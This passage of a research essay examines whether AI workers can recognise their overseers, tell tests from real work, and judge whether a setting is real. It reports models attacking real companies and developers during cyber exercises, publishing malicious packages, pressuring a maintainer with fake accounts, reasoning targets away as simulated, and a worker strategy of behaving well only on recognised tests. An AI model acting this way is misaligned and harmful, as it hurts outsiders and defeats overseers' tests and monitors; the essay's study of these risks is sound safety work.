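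Subject matter is much weaker evidence of who wrote a text when the writer didn't choose it. When Opus 5.5 guessed a reviewer's identity from the paper's title and abstract, it was right for 2% of 789 signed reviews. With the text of the review, it was right for 28%. Many specialists could review a given paper, but its authors chose the topic because they work on it. Similarly, an overseer with an unusual research interest might be recognisable from a question about it, while thousands of people could have sent a log line to check.

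Some texts contain an obvious clue, such as a reviewer's citations of their own work. Only 106 of the 1,559 signed reviews contained such citations. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of those and 17% of the rest.

More often, several weak clues combine to identify the writer. In one review for *Nature Sustainability*, the writer claimed to be mainly a wellbeing researcher and took a specialist view of how economic growth affects happiness in the long run. The spelling was British and the syntax seemed faintly non-native. Fable 5.2 named the right person from these clues, with a stated confidence of 27%. Huang, Cao and Yang would call this a combination leak.

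That explanation is more convincing than the ones Piper got. Desai and colleagues also had one of their models use web searches to check thousands of factual claims in the explanations that it and three other models had given for ICML reviews. It found support for 96% of the claims it could assess. But a true claim about a reviewer isn't necessarily what led the model to the name.

### Familiarity with the writer

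A model's familiarity with a writer is the best predictor of whether it will recognise them. Desai and colleagues measured familiarity by giving the model only a name or username and asking it to rate how familiar it was with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it had rated 0 and 76% of those by people it had rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted its successes better than the number of posts did.

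Public fame had a similar effect. Fable 5.2 recognised 4% of the stories by authors with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, and all 34 stories by authors whose books had more than 10,000 ratings there.

A model trained on a person's work can estimate how likely that person is to use a certain phrase or raise a certain point, which is the likelihood in Bayes' rule. It has no such estimate for a writer absent from its training data, much like the worker that didn't know what "washout" meant. Familiarity also raises the prior, because a model is unlikely to consider a name that was rare in its training data.

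Extra reasoning can partly make up for a weak memory. The researchers tested this on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, with Fable 5.2 set to four levels of reasoning effort:

| Familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% | 7% | 18% | 38% |
| Moderately familiar | 70% | 72% | 71% | 85% |
| Very familiar | 88% | 90% | 90% | 89% |

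The model recognised very familiar users about 90% of the time, however little it reasoned. More reasoning helped most with slightly familiar users, though the researchers estimated that gain from only 19 accounts. Limiting how long a worker can reason might therefore keep an overseer hidden if they are barely familiar to the worker, but it would not help a prolific writer.

One model's ratings of its familiarity with authors also predict how well another model will recognise their stories. Opus 5.5 recognised 56% of the stories by authors that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had rated as familiar, and fewer than 1% of the others. An overseer who distrusts a worker could therefore ask a more trusted model which team members it is familiar with, and have someone else write the fragments.

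### Confidence and what a worker could do with a name

A hostile worker doesn't need to recognise its overseer every time if it can tell when it has done so correctly. It could behave well by default and change its behaviour only when it has recognised the overseer. On the recently published texts, Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were correct. Those answers included about four-fifths of all the authors it identified correctly. It gave a wrong name with a confidence of 80% or more in only 0.3% of its answers.

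Fable 5.2 was, if anything, underconfident, with an average confidence of 17% and an accuracy of 27%. DeepSeek's model was very overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

Some evidence suggests that models treat people they recognise differently. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues studied what happens when a model infers that its user is a particular well-known AI researcher or belongs to certain AI organisations. Some models then expressed less confidence about their own behaviour, were less suspicious of potentially harmful requests, or reasoned more often. The effects varied with the model and the person it recognised. Zhong and colleagues also point out that software for AI agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, puts the user's email address into the model's input. An overseer who wants to stay anonymous has to remove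 such details before worrying about writing style.

A worker could also use its knowledge to impersonate someone. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write comments in the style of Reddit users, given only their usernames and a forum, and then asked it who had written them. For 74 of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended user. They didn't test whether the imitations would fool people, but fooling another model might be enough in a system where workers pass messages to each other.

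A model may decline to name a text's author even when it has a good idea who wrote it, so asking isn't a reliable way to find out what it knows. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 14 of the 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers ran it through the programming interface, and for 323 when they ran it inside Claude Code. In a follow-up test, many of the refusals in Claude Code concerned writers the model had rated as familiar, and in most of them it cited the harm of accusing the wrong person.

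### Text that a model has rewritten or written

An overseer could have another model reword each fragment before the worker sees it. Desai and colleagues tried this by telling Gemini 4 Argon to make the author's style harder to identify without changing the content. They then asked Opus 5.5 to identify the original author from the reworded versions.

Its accuracy fell from 41% to 16% on the confidential reviews and from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's authors are identifiable mostly from its content. Well-known authors were also hard to hide. Of 34 stories by writers it knew very well, Opus 5.5 recognised 32 before the rewording and an average of 27.5 afterwards. The researchers tried the reworded texts only on Opus 5.5 and Argon itself, so Fable 5.2 might well recognise more of them.

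A person is much harder to identify when a model has written the whole text. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 45% of the signed reviews that an AI detector labelled as human-written, but for only 3.5% of those the detector labelled as AI-written. For papers, the figures were 85% and 13%. If models replaced the people in a tree of questions like Ought's, a person would write only the top question. The wording of the fragments further down would reveal little about who had asked it, although their subject could still help identify the person.

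The style of such a fragment would instead point to the company whose model wrote it. Desai and colleagues collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies, and asked five models to name the source of each. Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including all 29 shorter than 500 words, so it needs much less text to identify a company than to identify most people. It rarely identified which of a company's models had written a text, and it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

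The method is less dependable than these figures suggest. Fable 5.2 named the right company for only 35% of the texts from the other eight companies, and usually attributed the rest to Anthropic or OpenAI. As a result, it was right only 51% of the time when it answered "Anthropic" and 39% when it answered "OpenAI". It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to Anthropic. The researchers consider this consistent with reports that Moonshot trained its model on Claude's output. The percentages also depend on the mix of texts, since 21 of the 34 models came from the eight smaller companies. A worker that has reason to expect instructions from one of the three largest would be right far more often.

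Even a correct answer reveals little about the overseer. Telling three equally likely companies apart provides 1.6 bits of information, and many people use each company's models. A worker might learn more from knowing that a model wrote its instructions, which Fable 5.2 can also usually detect. The worker could take this as a sign that no person has looked closely at that part of the task.

### Reviews compared with subtasks

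The ICML reviewers are a good stand-in for the people who might oversee an AI project, since they are machine-learning researchers and many have published papers. If someone like this writes a page of instructions in their own words, a model like Fable 5.2 has a fair chance of identifying the writer.

Subtasks are often much shorter and plainer than reviews. Piper and McArdle's successful tests used at least about 125 words, and the Reddit comments all had 200 or more. None of these tests involved a one-line question. Almost anyone would phrase "when did [a] happen?" the same way, so its style reveals almost nothing about the writer. Its subject would also reveal nothing as long as the pointer [a] stayed closed.

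Christiano's limit of 10⁸ possible inputs allows 27 bits of information. That is less than the 33 needed to single out one person in the world, but more than twice the 12 needed to pick one from the ICML list. Such a limit therefore hides an overseer better when the worker starts with more candidates. Clues to a person's identity also add up across fragments, as clues to a task's purpose do.

Knowing a researcher's name doesn't establish what a project is for or how much depends on it, because the researcher may be running several projects at once. Lermen and colleagues describe an attack that suggests models don't always act on what they could infer about a purpose. A researcher named Li wanted to identify scientists from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Li got past the models' safeguards by splitting the job into steps that each looked harmless, and identified 6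 of 24 scientists. The models may not have inferred what the steps were for, or they may have inferred it and helped anyway.

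## Recognising that a question is a test

Models can often tell from a question that somebody is probably testing their abilities and doesn't need the answer. This ability, called *evaluation awareness*, would let a hostile worker answer an overseer's hidden test questions correctly and sabotage only the real work. Models also sometimes mistake a real system for a simulation.

### Thirty million tokens before suspicion

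BrowseComp is a *benchmark*, a standard set of test questions, that measures how well AI agents find obscure information on the web. It has 1,266 short questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, which draws on Anthropic's own account from March 2026, reports that on two of these questions Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking a test and which test it was.

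In one of these cases, the model began with an ordinary search and processed about 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from dozens of websites in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, it suspected that the question came from a benchmark. Anthropic attributes this suspicion to the question's "extremely specific nature", which made it look invented. The model also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit this. It then went through the benchmarks it knew, ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions, and concluded that the question came from BrowseComp. In both cases, the model then obtained the answers.

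The only clue in the question itself was how specific it was. Very specific questions are presumably more common in benchmarks than in ordinary requests, so this already made a test more likely. The model found out that the question was also hard to answer only when its searches failed. That made a test more likely still, because people who write this kind of benchmark choose hard questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes two set-ups. In one, a single agent searched the web and could use up to 10 million tokens. In the other, a rough version of Ought's tree, a coordinating agent with no tools of its own gave jobs to subagents, which could search, open pages and run code.

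Anthropic puts the rate of such cases at 0.24% (3 of 1,266 problems) for the single agent and 0.87% (11 problems) for the set-up with subagents. It reports the same numbers in the system card for "unintended solutions" of any kind, so they probably include cases where the model came across a leaked answer without recognising the test. On 16 further problems, the model tried the strategy that had worked on the first two, but technical obstacles stopped it.

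Dividing the work among subagents didn't stop the agents from recognising that the question was a test; the coordinator sent subagents to look for the benchmark. The higher rate of unintended solutions suggests that dividing the work made them easier to reach, perhaps because more agents could search more of the web.

A cap on the length of the question wouldn't have prevented it either. A worker with web access adds to its fragment whenever it opens a page, so an input limit has to cover what the worker looks up as well as what the overseer sends. The first page of search results would have exceeded Christiano's cautious limit of about ten words. The large computing budget mattered too, because the model started considering where the question came from only after its ordinary searches had failed.

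### Telling tests from real use on request

Opus 4.6 needed much less text to recognise BrowseComp as a test when asked about it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed the model 20 short BrowseComp exchanges and asked several questions about each, such as whether it came from a real person with a real problem. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each judged all 20 to be tests.

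A model can also achieve this by calling everything a test. In another of their experiments, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their verdicts were "test". Researchers therefore prefer a measure that depends only on how well a model tells the two kinds of text apart. *AUROC* is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that classifies three-quarters of each kind correctly would typically have an AUROC of about 0.83.

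The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues released in 2024, includes 400 questions on recognising tests. For each one, a model reads a short text, such as a request for a lecture on a project-planning method, and says whether its answer would probably be used to evaluate its capabilities. These texts are closer in length to a fragment of a task than the other materials in these studies.

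*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the questions and compared 18 models with 36 people (engineers, doctoral students and high-school students). The median model beat the people on only one of the 13 abilities compared: judging whether a text came from testing, training or real use. The comparison used only about a dozen questions per ability.

In *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) used whole transcripts instead. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources to test nine leading models. The models' best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. People did better overall. Devbunova (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026) puts the human score at 0.92. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*,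 2026) put the human score at 0.819, perhaps because they used only the chats.

People did better on long transcripts and models on short texts, possibly because the two require different skills. A long transcript lets a reader judge whether the user behaves like someone with a real problem. With a single question, the reader has to know what test questions look like, and models have read far more of them than people have.

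Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues updated the method with 413 transcripts from 29 benchmarks and 333 from real use. Among 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of the three large American companies did best, so later models may well do better. The wording of the question also affected scores, so the researchers wrote or adapted 20 questions and chose up to five for each model. Using a fixed set could lower a model's score by as much as 0.08.

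One of the 20 questions asks whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone in the real world. GPT-5.4 answered no in at least 90% of cases on nine of 13 benchmarks, but in only 35% on two others. All of these cases were tests, so on those two benchmarks it usually saw real-world stakes where there were none.

Recognising a test is also separate from recognising the kind of work it imitates. On two benchmarks of realistic jobs, one in software repair and one in office work, GPT-5.4 nearly always described the motive as practical. When asked where the same transcripts came from, it nearly always attributed them to a test. One office task was to build a financial model in a spreadsheet, with a note that someone would grade the final message. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated the note as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 answered that real workflows also include reviews.

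These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, but it may not consider the question unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet spontaneously reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Models that answer without writing out their reasoning mention suspecting a test less than 1% of the time, but a model that doesn't mention it may still have noticed.

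### Signals inside the model

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests to it that it is, and a hostile model could lie. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, instead looked at the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes at each layer while reading. They gave Llama 3.3 70B about 200 questions, such as whether it knew it was being evaluated, each once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the average activations for the two answers gives a direction, which serves as a detector called a *linear probe*. The further a new text's activations lie in that direction, the more the text resembles a test to the model.

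The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on the 400 questions of the Situational Awareness Dataset. Classifying by prompt length alone gave 0.584, counting special characters gave 0.598, and random directions gave 0.517. So the activations carried information about testing that those simple features didn't capture.

In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to 15 publicly downloadable models from four families. The models had between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The signal grew with model size, roughly following a power law, and the researchers proposed using this relationship to forecast evaluation awareness in larger models.

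The growth may not be so regular. The researchers suspected that the Qwen models had seen some test material in training, so they left out that family, whose signal didn't rise with size. They also chose each model's best layer using the same questions they used to score it, and larger models have more layers to choose from. Nayan and colleagues later got an AUROC of 0.86 from a probe on a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters, higher than the 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues got for a model seventy times as large.

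Size also has a modest effect on what models say when asked. Nayan and colleagues gave 500 chats from Needham's collection to 37 open models. Those with 2 billion parameters or fewer did little better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. A tenfold increase in size added about 0.07 to the score. *Instruction tuning*, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, added between 0.05 and 0.17. Models may learn what tests look like during pretraining, but they seem to need further training to use that knowledge in their answers.

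### From format to context

Size may have a larger effect on which clues a model uses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify 400 prompts and explain their verdicts step by step. Half the prompts came from the Situational Awareness Dataset. The rest were 100 school maths problems from a benchmark and 100 real chats. A larger model then sorted the explanations into four kinds:

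- *Task formatting*, such as multiple-choice options or stiff, formal phrasing.
- *Synthetic inputs*, such as invented websites or placeholder names.
- *Memorisation*, where the model recalls a particular benchmark.
- *Meta-reasoning*, where it works out from the context that somebody is testing a particular ability.

In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90% of the reasons for recognising a question as a test. In models with about 12 billion, they made up about 60%, and memorisation and meta-reasoning together made up about 35%. Opus 4.6 used both memorisation and meta-reasoning on BrowseComp, when it reasoned about the question's purpose and then went through the benchmarks it could recall.

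An editing experiment gave some support to this pattern. Singh and Chaudhary had a model remove the test-like wording from 200 prompts that had looked very much like tests. The three smallest models then changed their verdict to "real use" for an average of 54% of the prompts, and the three larger ones for 43%, so both groups still recognised many of the prompts as tests. When the researchers also pushed the models' activations away from the "test" direction, the average share of changed verdicts across all six models rose to about 70%.

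The exact percentages depend on the prompts, since format is the easiest way to tell a school maths problem from a chat. They also rely on the models' own explanations, which may differ from what caused the verdicts, as in Piper's experiment with ChatGPT. A model with 12 billion parameters is also small by current standards.

### Recognising a format without recognising a purpose

Many benchmarks have a distinctive format, so a model could score well at spotting tests by recognising the format, without knowing what a question is for. Devbunova tested this by separating format from purpose. In half the material, benchmark questions and real users' requests kept their usual formats. The other half swapped the formats, with test items in casual language and real requests that a model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

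Devbunova then trained two probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one using only the usual pairings and the other using all four kinds of text.

| Text | Called a test by the probe with usual pairings | Called a test by the probe with all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test questions in casual language | 0.0% | 100% |
| Real requests in casual language | 0.0% | 0.0% |
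| Real requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe had learned to recognise only benchmark format. Rewriting real requests in an academic tone, without a benchmark's structure, rarely led it to classify them as tests. The second probe's success suggests that the activations also contain information about purpose. But all the casual test items came from one collection of dialogues, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection instead.

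Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's texts to test what models say when asked, and the results support the objection. Their best open model scored only 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chats to 0.508, and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, which is no better than guessing. Across the models, scores on the ordinary chats didn't predict scores on these texts.

Neutral paraphrases of questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset made 13 of 36 models significantly less accurate. Rewriting the questions lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 58% to 34%. Yet a probe trained on activations for the original wording still separated the rewritten questions with an AUROC of at least 0.98. Because the probe was trained with labelled examples, this result shows that the information was present, but not that the model used it.

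Another experiment suggests that models do use some of this information. Nayan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B harmful requests while pushing its activations along a direction that separates tests from real use. Pushing towards "test" raised the share of requests it complied with by up to 7.5 percentage points, and pushing towards "real use" lowered it by up to the same amount. Pushing equally hard in random directions had no such effect.

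Much of what looks like evaluation awareness in small open models is therefore recognition of a format. This may not hold for the leading models, because these experiments covered only open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The behaviour of Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp is hard to explain by format alone, since the model reasoned about why anyone would ask such a question.

The objection also raises a problem for anyone who splits tasks, because a worker that relies on format would mistake many real fragments for tests. A fragment is usually short, self-contained and formal, like a benchmark question. For example, "How many days passed between the end of washout and the first visit in arm B?" could come from a school exam. This mistake might make a hostile worker behave well more often, but it might also lead a careless one to conclude that nothing depends on its answer.

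### How much of a prompt a model needs

McArdle shortened her own writing step by step to find out when recognition fails. None of these researchers did that with their prompts, but some of their results still give an indication.

Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each token contributed to a model's verdict. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution in Phi-3 Mini and about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. For a small model, a short fragment might therefore contain nearly all the evidence or hardly any, depending on whether it includes the few important tokens. Larger models draw on more of the text, so removing a few words would remove less of the evidence they use.

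Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cut real coding conversations down to the first request and one reply. Models then rated them as tests 57% to 72% of the time, depending on which model had written the reply. Uncut conversations got average ratings of 41% to 60%. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions may have differed, but it fits the idea that real work looks more like a test without the later messages, which show a person reacting to what the model did. When the judging model wrote its own reply to the same requests, the rating fell to between 39% and 49%, so it depended heavily on text the user hadn't written.

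Nguyen and colleagues applied their probe to four sets of prompts for studying deception. It classified 81% to 100% of the prompts in three of the sets as tests, but only 37% in the fourth, where the prompts were short and realistic. The researchers thought that brevity and realism might explain the lower figure, but they couldn't separate the two effects.

Reading the activations at different points in a text is a more direct method. Most language models process text from left to right, so the activations at any point depend only on the text up to that point. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes readings at the beginning and end of the user's message, at five points in the model's reasoning, and shortly after the answer begins. More readings within the message would show how quickly recognition develops, without the need to cut the prompt.

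### What recognition is worth to a saboteur

A hostile worker can benefit from recognising tests even if it often gets them wrong. Suppose that its "test" scores for tests and for real work follow two bell curves of equal width, and that it draws the line halfway between them. Then the share of each kind that it classifies correctly is

share correct = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.89 gives 81%. A verdict of "real" then multiplies the odds that the fragment is real by 81/19, or about 4, which amounts to 2 bits.

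Now suppose that one fragment in ten is a test, that the overseer notices every wrong answer to a test, and that the worker sabotages 20 fragments, choosing only those it judges to be real. The last column gives the worker's chance of avoiding every test.

| Who judged what | AUROC | Share correct | Chance of avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker that guesses | 0.50 | 50% | 12% |
| Best open model, format separated from purpose (Nayan and colleagues) | 0.622 | 59% | 22% |
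| Best open model, ordinary chats (Nayan and colleagues) | 0.714 | 66% | 32% |
| Best model, all transcripts (Needham and colleagues) | 0.83 | 75% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues) | 0.89 | 81% | 59% |
| Best model, agents using tools (Needham and colleagues) | 0.95 | 88% | 74% |

Needham's best model would misclassify a quarter of the transcripts, but a saboteur with the same skill would still have an almost even chance of escaping detection. It could do better by acting only when it was most confident. However, the scores come from whole transcripts, and most single fragments would presumably reveal less.

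Clues that a question is a test can add up across fragments, as clues to a task's purpose do. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the structure and formatting of prompts and the available tools as possible sources of such clues. If each fragment multiplied the odds of a test by 1.4, ten independent fragments from the same test would multiply them by about 30. Clues add up this way only if the fragments are all tests or all real. If an overseer scatters single tests at random among real work, the clues in one fragment are no evidence about the next.

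The best way to keep a model from recognising a test is to build the test from real work. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed taking real conversations, removing the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that such conversations still contain traces of the original model. Even after they replaced the last nine messages, the identity of that model accounted for about 10% of the variation in how test-like a conversation looked, nearly as much as before the replacement.

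A fragment that contains no earlier replies has no such traces. An overseer could keep real fragments whose answers it has already checked and send them to other workers as tests. The question about days between two dates would then have the same text whether or not it was a test, so the worker could infer almost nothing from it about whether it was being tested. The worker also couldn't look the question up in a published benchmark. This works only for fragments whose answers the overseer can check, and a worker that remembered answering the same fragment would recognise the repeat.

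## Misjudging whether the setting is real

A worker that mistakes real work for an exercise may do damage it would otherwise avoid. In several cybersecurity tests that came to light in 2026, AI models attacked companies and people who had nothing to do with the tests. Some models wrote that their targets were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real.

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the model could have known its targets were real, whether it reached the right conclusion, and whether that conclusion affected what it did.

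### Exercises with a real internet connection

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in capture-the-flag exercises from the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". Each prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could attack.

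Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. After the exercise shut down its target machine, an internal research model broke into neighbouring systems that belonged to strangers. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one in its instructions. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to give up, and eventually broke into an outsider's machine.

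*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a similar incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintains the project into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

In this case, the internet connection was deliberate. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports a total of 19 instances in 122 attempts by the agents AISI tested.

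### What the models could have known

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the real internet, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated only three (1%) as real. It described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the remaining 27%.

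So copies that saw only one piece judged the situation better than the worker that had seen everything. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Anthropic asked the copies whether the output was real, while the worker had to raise the question itself. The copies also hadn't read the statement that there was no internet access. A worker that accepts this statement has to conclude that any internet it can reach is fake.

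Enough evidence should overcome such a statement. Suppose the statement leaves the worker with odds of 1 to 999 that the internet is real. Ten independent clues that each double the odds would bring them to about even, and twenty would bring the probability to 99.9%. In practice, clues are less independent, since anyone who can fake one website convincingly can probably fake another. But the worker also has to compare the chance that somebody built a replica of the internet for one exercise with the chance that the prompt is wrong.

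Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its setting was real. The internal research model did, spending about 50,000 tokens. It found genuine security certificates, but a well-known public resource was missing and replies seemed implausibly fast. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Separate copies judged that 66% of the same evidence pointed to a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. In 75% of Anthropic's replays of this period, the model again concluded that it was in a simulation, so the original error was not a one-off.

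### How they explained the evidence away

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that GitHub, the website hosting the software project, was probably "genuinely real", as quoted in iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. But it still treated the real developers it found there as part of the test.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether this inference was reasonable. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification in the answers. The most common relied on a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which Mythos 5 took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted for the exercise. Many human programmers use such assistants and keep such files, so the file is about as likely to appear with a human maintainer as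 with a planted AI agent.

Some of Mythos 5's justifications were circular. It assumed that the exercise had a solution and, because the other routes seemed blocked, concluded that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise. It also cited dates in 2026 as evidence that the world was artificial, although it really was 2026. A pretrained model learns what is normal from texts written before its release, so it can mistake the present for a fictional future.

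All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks also rewards conclusions that let the model continue, but their evidence for this is indirect.

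Mythos 5's answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Anthropic asked the model at many points in the record of the software-package incident whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though it had only gathered more evidence since then. More clues about a task's stakes may not help a worker that interprets each new one to fit what it is already doing.

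It is unclear whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanations. Anthropic first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation, but later regretted relying so heavily on the models' statements. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into text detected signs of "this is real" at 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated. The tool can invent things, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic told it that its answer would be private, up from 13%.

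The same reasoning could have misled an overseer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's explanations led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Replaying the decision

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 would have behaved differently if it had understood its situation correctly. They reconstructed the moment when it was about to submit its malicious code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from this moment, removed passages that wrongly described real people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the internet was live, that the developers were outside the exercise, and that an attack would affect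 real people.

For each version, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another program without internet access simulated realistic responses to its actions. For each, they also separately asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16, for a total of 225 per model.

Once it had about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it kept attacking in all 25 continuations. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it kept attacking in 3 of 25.

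Anthropic made similar changes to the records of its own incidents. The table gives the share of replays in which the model continued against the real target. For Opus 4.7, that share includes replays in which the model only read the company's pages.

| Model and incident | What researchers added | Continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, software package | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5, software package | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
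| Mythos 5, software package | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7, similarly named company | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, similarly named company | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, similarly named company | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, similarly named company | A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% |
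| Mythos 5, code submission | 16 clarifications | 100% |
| Mythos 5, code submission | 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | 12% |

The signs of a real internet made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that the target might be real (from about 11% of replays to 88%), but they hardly changed its actions.

Judging the stakes also requires knowing whether the people affected have agreed, and Opus 4.7 got this wrong. When asked, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission, apparently because it could reach the company's site from the exercise and the names matched. Since it already knew the company was real, more evidence of that made no difference, but evidence that it lacked permission did.

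One result in the table seems to conflict with the others. A flat statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package by the original route, but similar statements in AISI's summary didn't stop it from attacking the maintainer. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement immediately before the decision, whereas up to 50 turns of the model's own activity followed AISI's summary. In another Anthropic experiment, a reminder of the exercise's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

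Recognising a real company's name did not reliably make the internal research model stop. It stopped in the original run, but it did so within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point. It always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. Asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that the target was real, it said no in 225 of 300 answers. In 210 of those 225, it then continued anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing its plans.

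### How far the replays can be trusted

The replays were simulations, so a model that called them simulated was right. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this explains their main results, because Mythos 5 considered in only 9% of its replays whether the responses to its actions were fake. The edited summary also still contained the model's plan of attack, so the model was reading both a plan to continue and a statement that continuing would hurt people. This makes the result less surprising, though no less worrying for an overseer whose agents carry their own notes from one stage to the next.

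Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap remained clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or fewer. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated, which makes its behaviour hard to interpret. The later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of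 the improvement would carry over to real work.

### False context and missing context

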